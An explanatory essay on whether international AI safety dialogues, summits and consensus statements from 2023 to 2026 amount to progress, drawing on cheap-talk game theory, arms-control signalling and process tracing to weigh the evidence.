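# Whether Dialogues, Summits and Consensus Statements Count as AI Safety Progress

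## What is convened, what is signed, and what is disputed

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or lose control of it. Since 2023, much of the field's public activity has taken place in meetings. Scientists, governments and companies have met in Oxford, Seoul, Singapore, Geneva and elsewhere, and have signed declarations, pledges and research agendas, almost none of which are binding. People who follow the subject disagree about whether this is progress. Some think talk is taking the place of action, while others think the meetings lay groundwork that nobody could lay quickly once something had gone wrong.

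Convening means bringing people together for a dialogue, summit or drafting meeting, and includes any text they sign there. A consensus statement is a non-binding text that the participants jointly endorse. Most of these texts concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

### Who attends and what they sign

The best-known scientist dialogues are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started in October 2023. The fifth took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Over three days, the participating scientists and governance specialists drafted and signed a statement asking states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. The full text appears in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026),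 a news item from the Beijing institute that Zhang founded. The signatories spoke only for themselves. Governments and developers would have to carry out nearly all their recommendations, and neither group had promised to do so.

One series of government summits on AI began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, with company executives and researchers attending alongside ministers. The New Delhi summit, in February 2026, was the biggest gathering on AI up to then, according to *Do AI summits work?* (2026), from the think tank Chatham House. A summit usually produces a declaration signed by governments, which can pass laws. But no court or inspector enforces the declaration, so a government that loses interest risks little more than embarrassment. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, compares two American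 speeches to show how fast interest can fade. In 2023 Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of addressing "the full spectrum of AI risk". In Paris in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety. The United Nations has since opened its own forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. All 193 member states took part in its first meeting, in Geneva in July 2026, according to Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

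Companies make pledges at some of the same summits. In Seoul, sixteen companies signed the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *The AI Governance Arms Race* (Csernatoni, 2024) describes these as including a promise to publish risk and safety protocols. These protocols are safety frameworks, which set out how a company will assess and limit severe risks from its frontier models. The pledge has no more legal force than a declaration, but it is much easier to check because it names the companies, specifies what they promised to do, and came with a deadline, the Paris summit.

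A research-priority document lists the problems that its contributors think researchers should work on. The main example is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which came out of a conference in April 2025. More than 100 experts from 11 countries contributed, according to *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an essay on the OECD's AI site. Euronews (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sent representatives. A second meeting followed in May 2026, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the organisers' aim as driving public and private investment in safety research. But a list of priorities obliges nobody to fund them, so the document could fail completely without anyone breaking a commitment.

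Expert evidence reports require even less of governments. The nations at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel, over 100 experts contributed, and the writers kept full discretion over the content. Nominating a panel member does not commit a government to act on the findings. The UN has a similar scientific panel of 40 members. Tanner and colleagues note that its co-chairs made no policy recommendations in their first report because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

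Bommasani distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it, and forming a scientific consensus, which he defines as general agreement among a field's experts, based on rigorous evidence built up over time. He rates the International AI Safety Report as the best synthesis available and finds no established process anywhere for forming consensus on AI policy. By his definition of consensus, a text that a hundred invited people endorse after a short meeting is fairly weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks, whatever its title.

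Many of the same people also take part in several of these forums. Bengio co-founded the scientist dialogues, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel. Participants in a July 2026 policy discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, thought the forums were converging on the same risks and partly credited the two big reports, which share a chairman. The reports' agreement is some evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement between two groups with no members in common.

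### Track 1, Track 1.5 and Track 2

Diplomats instead sort meetings by whether officials are present. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that runs such meetings, defines Track 1 as direct communication between governments. Track 1.5 dialogues are less formal and bring together officials and outside experts. Track 2 dialogues include no officials.

The first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, were Track 1. Fudan University traces them to an agreement between the two presidents in San Francisco the previous November. AP reported in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) that each government issued its own summary afterwards, with the Americans complaining of China's "misuse of AI" and the Chinese of American restrictions. A China-US Track 1.5 dialogue began in 2023. Its third meeting, in Beijing in August 2026, brought Chinese agencies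 and think tanks together with American participants such as the Asia Society, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). The IDAIS meetings come closest to Track 2. Summits are hard to classify this way because executives and scientists attend but only governments sign the declaration.

Officials guard what they say because they can commit their governments. Outsiders can't commit anyone, but they can speculate freely and keep meeting when official relations are bad. Joseph Montville, whose definition a Princeton University study adopts, described Track 2 as unofficial interaction that helps leaders by exploring solutions without formal bargaining. He also saw it as a way to educate public opinion so that leaders could take risks for peace more safely. NTI's example of success is the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation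 Organization, which grew out of Track 2 discussions before officials took over. Oslo shows that such a handover can happen but not how often it does, because people rarely cite the talks that led nowhere.

The US and China had to restart official talks on AI in 2026. In May, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, a step MacCarthy and Schonander had urged in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). In September, the White House announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, though Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump,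 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### Main events, October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Scientists hold the first IDAIS meeting, in Oxford | Tsinghua AIR |
| November 2023 | Governments sign the Bletchley Declaration and commission an evidence report | Bommasani; Csernatoni |
| November 2023 | US and Chinese presidents agree in San Francisco to official AI talks | Fudan University |
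| During 2024 | IDAIS meets in Beijing, then in Venice | Tsinghua AIR |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold their first AI talks, in Geneva | AP |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign safety commitments in Seoul | Csernatoni |
| November 2024 | Presidents Biden and Xi affirm human control over the use of nuclear weapons | MacCarthy and Schonander |
| November 2024 | AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, launch an international network | MacCarthy and Schonander |
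| February 2025 | Governments meet at the Paris AI Action Summit | Tanner and colleagues |
| April 2025 | Singapore hosts the conference behind the first Singapore Consensus | Euronews |
| July 2025 | IDAIS meets in Shanghai | Tsinghua AIR |
| July 2025 | China proposes a World AI Cooperation Organization | Tanner and colleagues |
| February 2026 | Experts publish the second International AI Safety Report | Bengio and colleagues |
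| February 2026 | India hosts the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi | Chatham House |
| April 2026 | IDAIS meets in London | Tsinghua AIR |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi agree in Beijing to an official AI dialogue | MacCarthy and Schonander |
| May 2026 | Singapore hosts its second research-priorities meeting | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
| July 2026 | UN holds its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva | Tanner and colleagues |
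| July 2026 | Twenty-nine countries sign the agreement to set up China's proposed organisation | Tanner and colleagues |
| September 2026 | White House announces a US-China AI dialogue and incident channel | Berkowitz |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi meet in Shenzhen and discuss military AI | Reuters |

### The two positions

Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, has put the critics' case most fully. She calls the meetings "summit pageantry" in which leaders issue symbolic declarations and voluntary commitments that risk obscuring the need for enforceable rules. Companies can pick which voluntary norms to follow. She calls Bletchley an important first step, but she wants summits to lead to binding agreements and thinks they have not. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* is blunter, calling the draft statement that leaked at the Paris summit a "vague, fluffy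 document" without firm commitments. Jeffrey Prescott, also writing for Carnegie, suggested that a Trump-Xi summit may be remembered as the moment when both capitals and the AI industry "collectively chose ceremony over action".

Some critics think talks between rivals can do harm. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a hawkish camp that believes long negotiations serve China by delaying any change to the status quo, and adds that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden administration, thinks China sees American interest in talks as a chance to extract concessions, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*.

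Defenders answer that agreements need preparation. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo with Bengio among its many contributors, credits the first two summits with company commitments and new safety institutes. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who contributed to the Singapore Consensus, told Euronews that Paris had given people the mistaken impression that there was no agreement about AI safety, and that Singapore had been clever to correct it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects US-China dialogue to speed up the sharing of good practice in testing models for extreme risks. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want Washington and Beijing to develop a habit of talking before they need it.

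The two camps are less clearly divided than this suggests. The scientists at IDAIS-London, who plainly believe in meeting, asked for testing thresholds in a legal compact "rather than voluntary commitments alone", which is close to what Csernatoni wants. McGuire distrusts China's motives, yet MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as hoping for agreements that would constrain both countries. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves want no negotiation, just a regular exchange between technical experts. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* goes further and treats a signed agreement as the danger, since it could bind only the party that honours it. The lack of a binding agreement is therefore a serious objection to a summit that was supposed to produce rules, but not to a dialogue whose organisers never wanted any. People also disagree about the size of meetings, with Chatham House putting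 more hope in small expert meetings than in crowded summits.

### Three things that "progress" can mean

People who describe a meeting as progress may mean that it changed behaviour, made later change easier, or was worth the time and money spent on it. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and each needs different evidence.

Claiming that a meeting changed behaviour requires a view of what a company or government would have done without it. In the case of the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, MacCarthy and Schonander, who favour dialogue, point out that neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each thought human control was a good idea for its own reasons, and the two governments negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement. On that account the policy was real, but the meeting did not cause it. The same doubt applies to the Shenzhen understanding,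 because a military that never meant to let a machine launch major operations gives up nothing by agreeing not to. Game theorists would class such a promise as cheap talk, a message that requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked, although cheap talk can sometimes convey information.

Critics who say that declarations replace action are also claiming that declarations change behaviour, but for the worse. That claim needs the same kind of proof, such as a law that ministers were ready to pass but shelved because they had a declaration to show instead.

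A meeting can make later change easier even if it changes nothing at the time. People get to know their counterparts, settle on terms, or leave behind a draft that someone else picks up. Velasco and colleagues, for example, say the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on commitments from earlier summits. Such claims are hard to refute because a defender can always reply that the benefit has yet to arrive. At the 2024 Geneva meeting, the Americans sent technical experts, the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials, and by MacCarthy and Schonander's account the discussion drifted into politics and trade. Two years later, MacCarthy and Schonander were advising both governments on how to avoid a repeat. The failed meeting may have taught negotiators something useful, or the 2026 talks might have begun in the same place without it.

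It is even harder to judge whether a meeting was worthwhile, because it takes more than money. Officials and scientists give up time they could use for other work, and if McGuire is right about China's aims, a government may also make concessions. A small dialogue with a slim chance of easing a later treaty could be well worth holding. A huge summit that yields one modest pledge might not be, though much of its expense may have had little to do with safety. Indian officials expected a quarter of a million people in New Delhi, and Chatham House described a host seeking business and promoting Indian technology. It would be a mistake to count all of that summit's expense as spending on AI safety, or its attendance as a safety achievement.

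## When talk between rivals can change what they do

Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that cheap talk can have real effects, because a listener who believes something new may act differently. Critics who call a declaration cheap talk usually mean that it is worthless, but the term does not imply this in game theory.

In their example, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If Sally would hate a job that was too easy or too hard for her, she has no reason to lie, so she states her ability truthfully and the company believes her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the company learns nothing. She faces no direct penalty for lying in either case, so her words inform the company only when she and it want roughly the same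 thing.

### What a biased expert can get across

Most speakers share some of their listener's aims but not all. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information such a speaker can convey. For example, a scientist might know how dangerous a new AI system is, on a scale from 0 to 1, while a minister thinks every value equally likely. The minister wants rules as strict as the danger warrants, so 0.4 for a danger of 0.4. The scientist wants them stricter by a fixed amount, b, and the minister knows this. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the gap between the rules' actual strictness and the strictness that person wants.

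Exact figures are useless here. Suppose b is 0.1. The scientist would report a danger of 0.4 as 0.5 if the minister took her figures at face value. He would learn to subtract 0.1, so she would report 0.6, and so on without end. A vague report can avoid this, because the only exaggeration available may be too big to tempt her.

When b is 0.1, the scientist can usefully say only "low", for any danger below 0.3, or "high", for any danger above it. The minister responds by setting rules at the midpoint of the range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". Suppose the true danger is 0.25. The scientist would like rules of 0.35, but she can get only 0.15, which is 0.2 too lenient for her, or 0.65, which is 0.3 too strict, so she truthfully says "low". The split falls at 0.3 because at that level of danger she wants rules of 0.4, halfway between the minister's two responses.

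For the same reason, each range on the scale has to be wider than the one below it by 4b, and all of them have to fit between 0 and 1. N distinct messages are therefore possible only if 2N(N−1)b is less than 1. With b at 0.1, three messages are impossible because the formula gives 1.2. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven messages, and a bias of 0.05 allows up to three. At 0.25 or more, the scientist can convey nothing. In a corrigendum to the 1982 paper, Kono and Kandori (2021) found mistakes in the original proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it, so the theorem still holds.

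Governments often suspect scientists who warn about AI of wanting stricter rules than the evidence supports, and suspect company executives of wanting looser ones. In practice a minister has to guess b. If he guesses 0.25 or more, even an honest scientist can't convince him, because an exaggerator would use the same words. This is a practical reason to use procedures that make experts look less partisan, such as the UN panel's decision to leave policy recommendations out of its first report. With b at 0.1, "high" also covers more than twice as much of the scale as "low", so a scientist with a known lean towards alarm tells the minister more by reassuring him than by warning him.

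The same reasoning offers one explanation for why joint statements are so coarse. Officials might not have believed anything more specific than a sentence saying that the risks are serious. A less flattering explanation is that dozens of governments will sign only what none of them minds. Crawford and Sobel modelled a single speaker, not a drafting committee, and a paragraph that survives because nobody objects to it need not reflect what anyone knows. If the drafters would have written the same thing whatever the evidence, they were doing what game theorists call babbling. According to *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, every cheap-talk game has an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the listener pays no attention, and these are the only equilibria when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Farrell and Rabin find babbling implausible where people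 share a language and have no reason to lie. It is less implausible for rival governments, which share fewer interests than Sally and her employer.

### Promises between rivals

The scientist was reporting a fact. Governments and companies also announce plans, which they can sincerely intend and later drop. Suppose two countries, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The table gives their payoffs in two versions of the situation, with A's first. Higher numbers are better.

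| | Prisoner's dilemma | Aumann's game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 7, 7 | 9, 9 |
| A restrains, B races | 5, 8 | 0, 8 |
| A races, B restrains | 8, 5 | 8, 0 |
| Both race | 6, 6 | 7, 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, country A does better by racing whatever country B does. A gets 8 instead of 7 if B restrains itself, and 6 instead of 5 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 6 each, although mutual restraint would have given them 7 each. A promise of restraint changes nothing, because a country that completely believed its rival's promise would still race.

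In Robert Aumann's game, from *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), by contrast, A prefers restraint if B restrains (9 against 8) and racing if B races (7 against 0). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither country gains by changing its own choice alone. Games of this type are called stag hunts, and Farrell and Rabin retell Aumann's with two hunters who can catch a stag together or rabbits separately.

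A's best choice then depends on how confident it is that B will show restraint. If A puts that probability at q, restraint earns it an average of 9q, while racing earns 8q + 7(1−q), or 7 + q. Restraint is the better choice only if q is above 7/8. A country that is 80% sure of its rival will still race, because it expects 7.8 from racing and 7.2 from restraint. At 90% it will choose restraint, which earns 8.1 on average, compared with 7.9 for racing. If talk could raise both countries' confidence from 80% to 90%, both would switch from racing to restraint.

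Aumann doubted that talk between rivals could change what they do. A country that plans to race gets 8 if its rival restrains and only 7 if its rival races too, so it will promise restraint to encourage its rival to restrain. A country that does plan to restrain would make the same promise, so hearing it should not make the rival more confident that the country will restrain.

Farrell and Rabin call a promise self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed will want to keep it, and self-signalling if the speaker wants to be believed only when it is true. A promise of restraint is neither in the prisoner's dilemma, and in Aumann's game it is self-committing but not self-signalling. They grant the force of Aumann's argument but still "suspect that cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring the hunters together. Their best evidence is price-fixing. An invitation to fix prices is not self-signalling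 either, because each firm wants its competitor to cut output whatever it plans to do itself. Yet antitrust law discourages competitors from talking about prices, and experiments generally support the suspicion that such talk helps them collude. Farrell and Rabin add that people seem to lie less than theory predicts.

That is a reasonable hunch, but the experiments involve modest stakes, and a person who wouldn't deceive a stranger for a few dollars might well advise a government to deceive a rival. Hawkish critics of US-China dialogue make a version of Aumann's objection when they warn that China gains from American caution whether or not China intends to be cautious too. Chinese officials could make the same complaint about Washington. The problem arises in any race where each side wants the other to slow down, even if neither is especially dishonest.

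### Which game the AI race resembles

Talk is useless in a prisoner's dilemma but might help in a stag hunt, so its value depends largely on which game the AI race resembles. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark of strategic dilemmas, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and brinkmanship as chicken, a game in which each side wants to do the opposite of the other. If that is right, talks about how to test models have better prospects than talks about slowing down, even between the same two governments.

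Three RAND researchers, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), think the answer depends on beliefs about risk. Their paper, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, models two countries pursuing AGI, AI that can replace human thinking on most tasks. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either cuts corners to go faster, both lose c. A careful country facing a hasty rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. A country that races against a careful rival therefore gains (0.5−x)(A−B) but loses c. If the gain exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise they are in a coordination game with the structure of Aumann's. With A at 10, B at 2 and x at 0.2, the dividing line is a c of 2.4. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding cumulative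 existential risks to such a model could create room for cooperation.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar result and uses it against two writers who think restraint is hopeless. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would be unstable because breaking out would be too easy and too rewarding. Hunter Ash argues that building AGI and using it are the same act, so a country that held back could not retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%. The post shows that 50% is the right threshold only if catastrophe would be exactly as bad as winning would be good. If catastrophe would be nine times as bad, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of catastrophe passes 10%.

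This answers Ash on the type of game, but less fully on whether a country should hold back. Under the post's payoffs, if the chance of catastrophe is exactly at the 10% threshold, a country would have to be certain that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. It would need to be about 63% sure if the chance is 15%, and about 44% sure if it is 20%. Aschenbrenner's worry about breakout concerns that confidence, so it still applies if the game is a stag hunt.

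Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic. They consider a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and start from the usual reason for racing, that the winner could overpower every other military. If that is true, they argue, rivals have reason to attack before the project succeeds, and losing control of the system would be disastrous for its makers too. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, while a lone racer gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. In Aumann's game, which has the same structure, that chance must exceed seven in eight. Nobody has measured the real payoffs, so calling the race a "stag hunt" gives little idea of how much reassurance a government would need.

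The most detailed model is in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The paper sets the value of winning safely at 1, assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and calculates how bad a loss of control must be before a country prefers to pause. For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about who would win from a given lead, the thresholds are about 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both countries race whatever anyone promises, and above 8.9, each pauses even if the other doesn't. They face a trust problem that assurances could solve only if the harm falls between those figures. When one country is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader prefers to pause while the laggard prefers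 to race. Reassuring the laggard that the leader will pause would not help then, because the laggard already hopes to race while the leader holds back.

### Making a promise believable

A government can try to overcome Aumann's objection by sending a signal that would be costly for a deceiver. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. A leader sinks costs by paying up front, for example by mobilising troops. A leader ties hands by arranging to be punished later, usually by voters or other domestic audiences, if he goes back on his word. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilisation does both, because it costs money and improves the odds of winning a war, and he shows that bluffing then becomes possible. A costly signal therefore deserves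 more belief than a costless one, but it doesn't prove that the sender is sincere.

These ideas set a fairly demanding standard for AI diplomacy. A government that sets up a safety institute has sunk some money into it, but could still race if it thinks AGI would bring military dominance. The Seoul commitments tied hands a little more tightly by naming companies and setting a deadline, though a company that pledges only what it already planned to do gives nothing up. For governments, the penalty for breaking a promise depends on whether anyone at home remembers it, and a new administration may not feel bound by what the old one signed. Vance suffered no obvious embarrassment in Paris from what Harris had said about AI risk in 2023. Katzke and Futerman count public statements as a weak form of commitment and doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's interest in survival.

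Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, treats joining an international body as another possible commitment or costly signal. Joining is probably more burdensome than signing a declaration, if membership brings fees and reporting duties. A declaration that imposes no burden at first can also impose one later, if legislators copy its wording into law.

Rivals who deal with each other repeatedly can have something to lose by cheating. In his Nobel lecture, Aumann credited the theory of repeated games with explaining how trust and cooperation arise among selfish players. A country that cheats today loses its rival's cooperation tomorrow, and that threat can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, provided both sides care enough about the future and neither knows when the game will end. If they do know, both cheat in the last round because neither can be punished afterward. That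 leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they cheat then too, and so on back to the first round.

AGI might be such a last round. Abraham and colleagues therefore give each round some probability that one country succeeds and the game ends. When that probability is tiny, restraint can last if both countries do better in the meantime by developing carefully than by both racing. As the probability rises, the final prize matters more relative to the threat of future punishment. If the prize is large, repeated dealings may do less to restrain governments just as they come to think AGI is close. Regular meetings don't create that restraint by themselves. Officials who meet every six months can complain about cheating, but they also need to be able to detect it and have something to withhold in response.

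Inspection changes the kind of message a country can send. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with "verifiable disclosure", in which speakers can hide information but cannot lie about it. If countries could prove what they were training, a refusal to show it would look suspicious. In Katzke and Futerman's account, verification works without changing anyone's payoffs, because each country wants to restrain itself if the other does, and inspection lets it see whether the other is doing so.

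Inspections can also expose things a country needs to keep secret. Katzke and Futerman adopt the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation that arms control is rare because monitoring has to reveal enough to reassure a rival, but not so much that it endangers the country that permits it. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military systems are often functionally identical and closely entwined, so inspecting one means inspecting the other. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that would make military systems recognisable. Katzke and Futerman accept the problem for AI in general but think a superintelligence project would be an exception, because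 it would need data centres too large to hide. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to do it with far less computing power. That is a large concession, because developers have commercial reasons to attempt both.

### When experts change the payoffs

Political scientists who study expertise don't take each government's interests as given, as the games above do. Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, observes that officials facing an unfamiliar technical problem may not know what their interests are, and so turn to specialists. He calls a network of specialists an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Members gain influence by framing the problem, proposing solutions and taking posts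 inside governments and international secretariats, and a government they have persuaded may then persuade others.

In the model by Abraham and colleagues, experts with this kind of influence could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game by raising both governments' estimate of the shared cost c. They would have to persuade both, because an unconvinced government will race whatever its rival does. Each government also has to know that the other is persuaded, so Abraham and colleagues call for ways to establish common knowledge of the risks. Dialogues like IDAIS can help with this more than separate American and Chinese reports could, because scientists whom each government trusts sign the same text where both governments can see it.

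Haas's contributors traced expert influence in nuclear arms control, whaling and the protection of the ozone layer, partly by comparing countries where experts were active with those where they were not. Haas is clear that power limits what experts achieve. One contributor, John Ikenberry, studied the economic settlement between Britain and the United States after the Second World War. His case suggests that expert agreement was possible only in areas away from political conflict, and frontier AI is hardly one of them. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, adds that most later research focused narrowly on groups of scientists and single cases, so it is hard to say how often experts succeed.

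It is also doubtful whether AI safety has an epistemic community in Haas's sense. The scientists who sign IDAIS statements probably come close, but they attend the dialogues by invitation, and Katzke and Futerman describe experts as divided over how hard a superintelligence would be to control. A minister who wanted a different answer could therefore find a credentialled expert who would give it.

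Roussel and colleagues nonetheless believe that perceptions are shifting towards caution. They cite the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, the one-sentence warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed two months later, and the Bletchley Declaration. Much of this evidence is cheap talk. It shows that many people were willing to express concern, and the new safety institutes show that some governments would spend money on it. Neither shows that a government now fears losing control more than losing the race. Both fears can grow together, and if the prize for winning seems to grow faster than the danger, two increasingly worried governments will still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

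## What evidence would show that a meeting changed behaviour

Game theory shows that talk can change what governments do, but not whether a particular meeting did. That requires an estimate of what would have happened without the meeting (the counterfactual). Suppose a country hosts an AI summit in May and signs a pledge to test advanced models, and in September its government doubles the budget of its testing body. The summit's organisers will probably say the summit led to the increase. Five questions help to decide whether they are right, and the same questions work equally well for a company pledge or a scientists' dialogue.

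1. Did anyone do something costly, beyond signing a text?
2. Did they do it after the meeting, and was it not already planned?
3. Do drafts, officials or participants trace it to the meeting?
4. Do rival explanations, or the actions of people who stayed away, give a different picture?
5. Did it last once incentives turned against it?

Doubling a budget, unlike signing a second declaration, is costly because the money could have gone elsewhere. Governments like to save announcements for summits and the months around them, so the date of an announcement may not show when the decision was made. If the finance ministry approved the increase in March, the summit in May didn't cause it, even if the public heard about it only in September.

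To trace the decision to the summit, a researcher would look for a draft budget that cites the pledge, or an official who remembers the minister asking for the money on the way home. An official who disliked the summit is a better witness than one who organised it. The researcher would also look for other possible causes, such as a company releasing an alarming new model that July. If governments that stayed away from the summit doubled their budgets too, the model is the more likely cause. This comparison is rough, because governments that go to a summit tend to care more about the subject already, and the others can copy them.

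The last question is how much the meeting mattered. A budget increase still counts as a change if a new government cancels it after two years. But if the testing body stays open under a government that would rather close it, the pledge may have created something hard to undo.

### How far each trace should change an estimate

Political scientists call this kind of investigation process tracing. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence, chosen and analysed in light of the researcher's hypotheses. He wants researchers to begin by carefully describing the situation at several points in time. To show that a summit changed a budget, for example, they need to know what the budget was before the summit.

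Collier sorts evidence into four types, according to whether a hypothesis fails without it and whether it is enough to confirm the hypothesis. The table applies these types to the imaginary budget, starting from a 20% probability that the summit caused the increase. All the percentages are invented.

| Type of test | Evidence | Chance of finding it if the summit mattered | Chance if it didn't | New estimate if found | New estimate if missing |
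|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The minister praises the summit in a budget speech | 20% | 10% | 33% | 18% |
| Hoop | The increase first appears in drafts written after the summit | 95% | 50% | 32% | 2% |
| Smoking gun | A treasury memo gives the pledge as the reason | 30% | 2% | 79% | 15% |
| Doubly decisive | Full cabinet minutes show ministers reversing a refusal because of the pledge | 95% | 1% | 96% | 1% |

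The estimates come from Bayes' rule. Suppose summits caused 200 of 1,000 such budget increases. Ministers would praise the summit in 40 of those 200 cases and in 80 of the other 800. Praise is therefore twice as likely when the summit caused the increase, but the summit still probably didn't cause it, because it did so in only 40 of the 120 cases with praise, or 33%.

The treasury memo would turn up in 60 of the 200 cases where the summit mattered and 16 of the 800 where it didn't, which makes it fifteen times as likely if the summit mattered. Of the 76 cases with a memo, the summit mattered in 60, or 79%. Not finding a memo is much weaker evidence, because most treasuries wouldn't write one even if the summit had persuaded them.

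The drafts, by contrast, are stronger evidence against the organisers' claim than for it. If the summit caused the increase, the increase should almost always appear only in drafts written after the summit. It would appear in an earlier draft in just 10 of those 200 cases, perhaps because officials acted in anticipation of the summit, but in 400 of the other 800. If an earlier draft does contain the increase, the chance that the summit caused it is therefore 10 out of 410, or about 2%.

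The conclusion also depends on the starting estimate. Someone who began at 5% would reach only 44% after reading the treasury memo, while someone who began at 50% would reach 94%, so sceptics and enthusiasts can read the same document correctly and still disagree. Repeated testimony can also inflate the estimate. If two participants independently recall the summit's influence, and each recollection is twice as likely if the summit mattered, the estimate rises from 20% to 50%. If the second participant is only repeating what the first told him, it should rise only to 33%. Such repetition is a real risk because the same scientists sit on several AI panels and dialogues.

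In a 2019 addendum, Collier recommends Bayesian tools over rigid categories and adds that rival explanations need not exclude each other. For example, the alarming model might have made ministers willing to spend money, and the summit might have given them something to fund. BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, warns that doubly decisive evidence is rarely available, so most judgements about meetings will have to rest on several weaker pieces of evidence.

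### Why a kept promise can prove little

A government can do what it promised even if the promise had no effect on its behaviour. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) explain why in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* They were replying to scholars who had found that states usually comply with treaties even when nobody enforces them, and concluded that enforcement matters little.

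Their analogy is a school board member who wants to know whether budget cuts have harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts the mistakes. Both districts' orchestras make few, although hers have lost 75% of their rehearsals, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras may have switched to easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States likewise choose their treaties, and seldom negotiate for months over promises they expect to break, so high compliance may only show that the promises were easy to keep.

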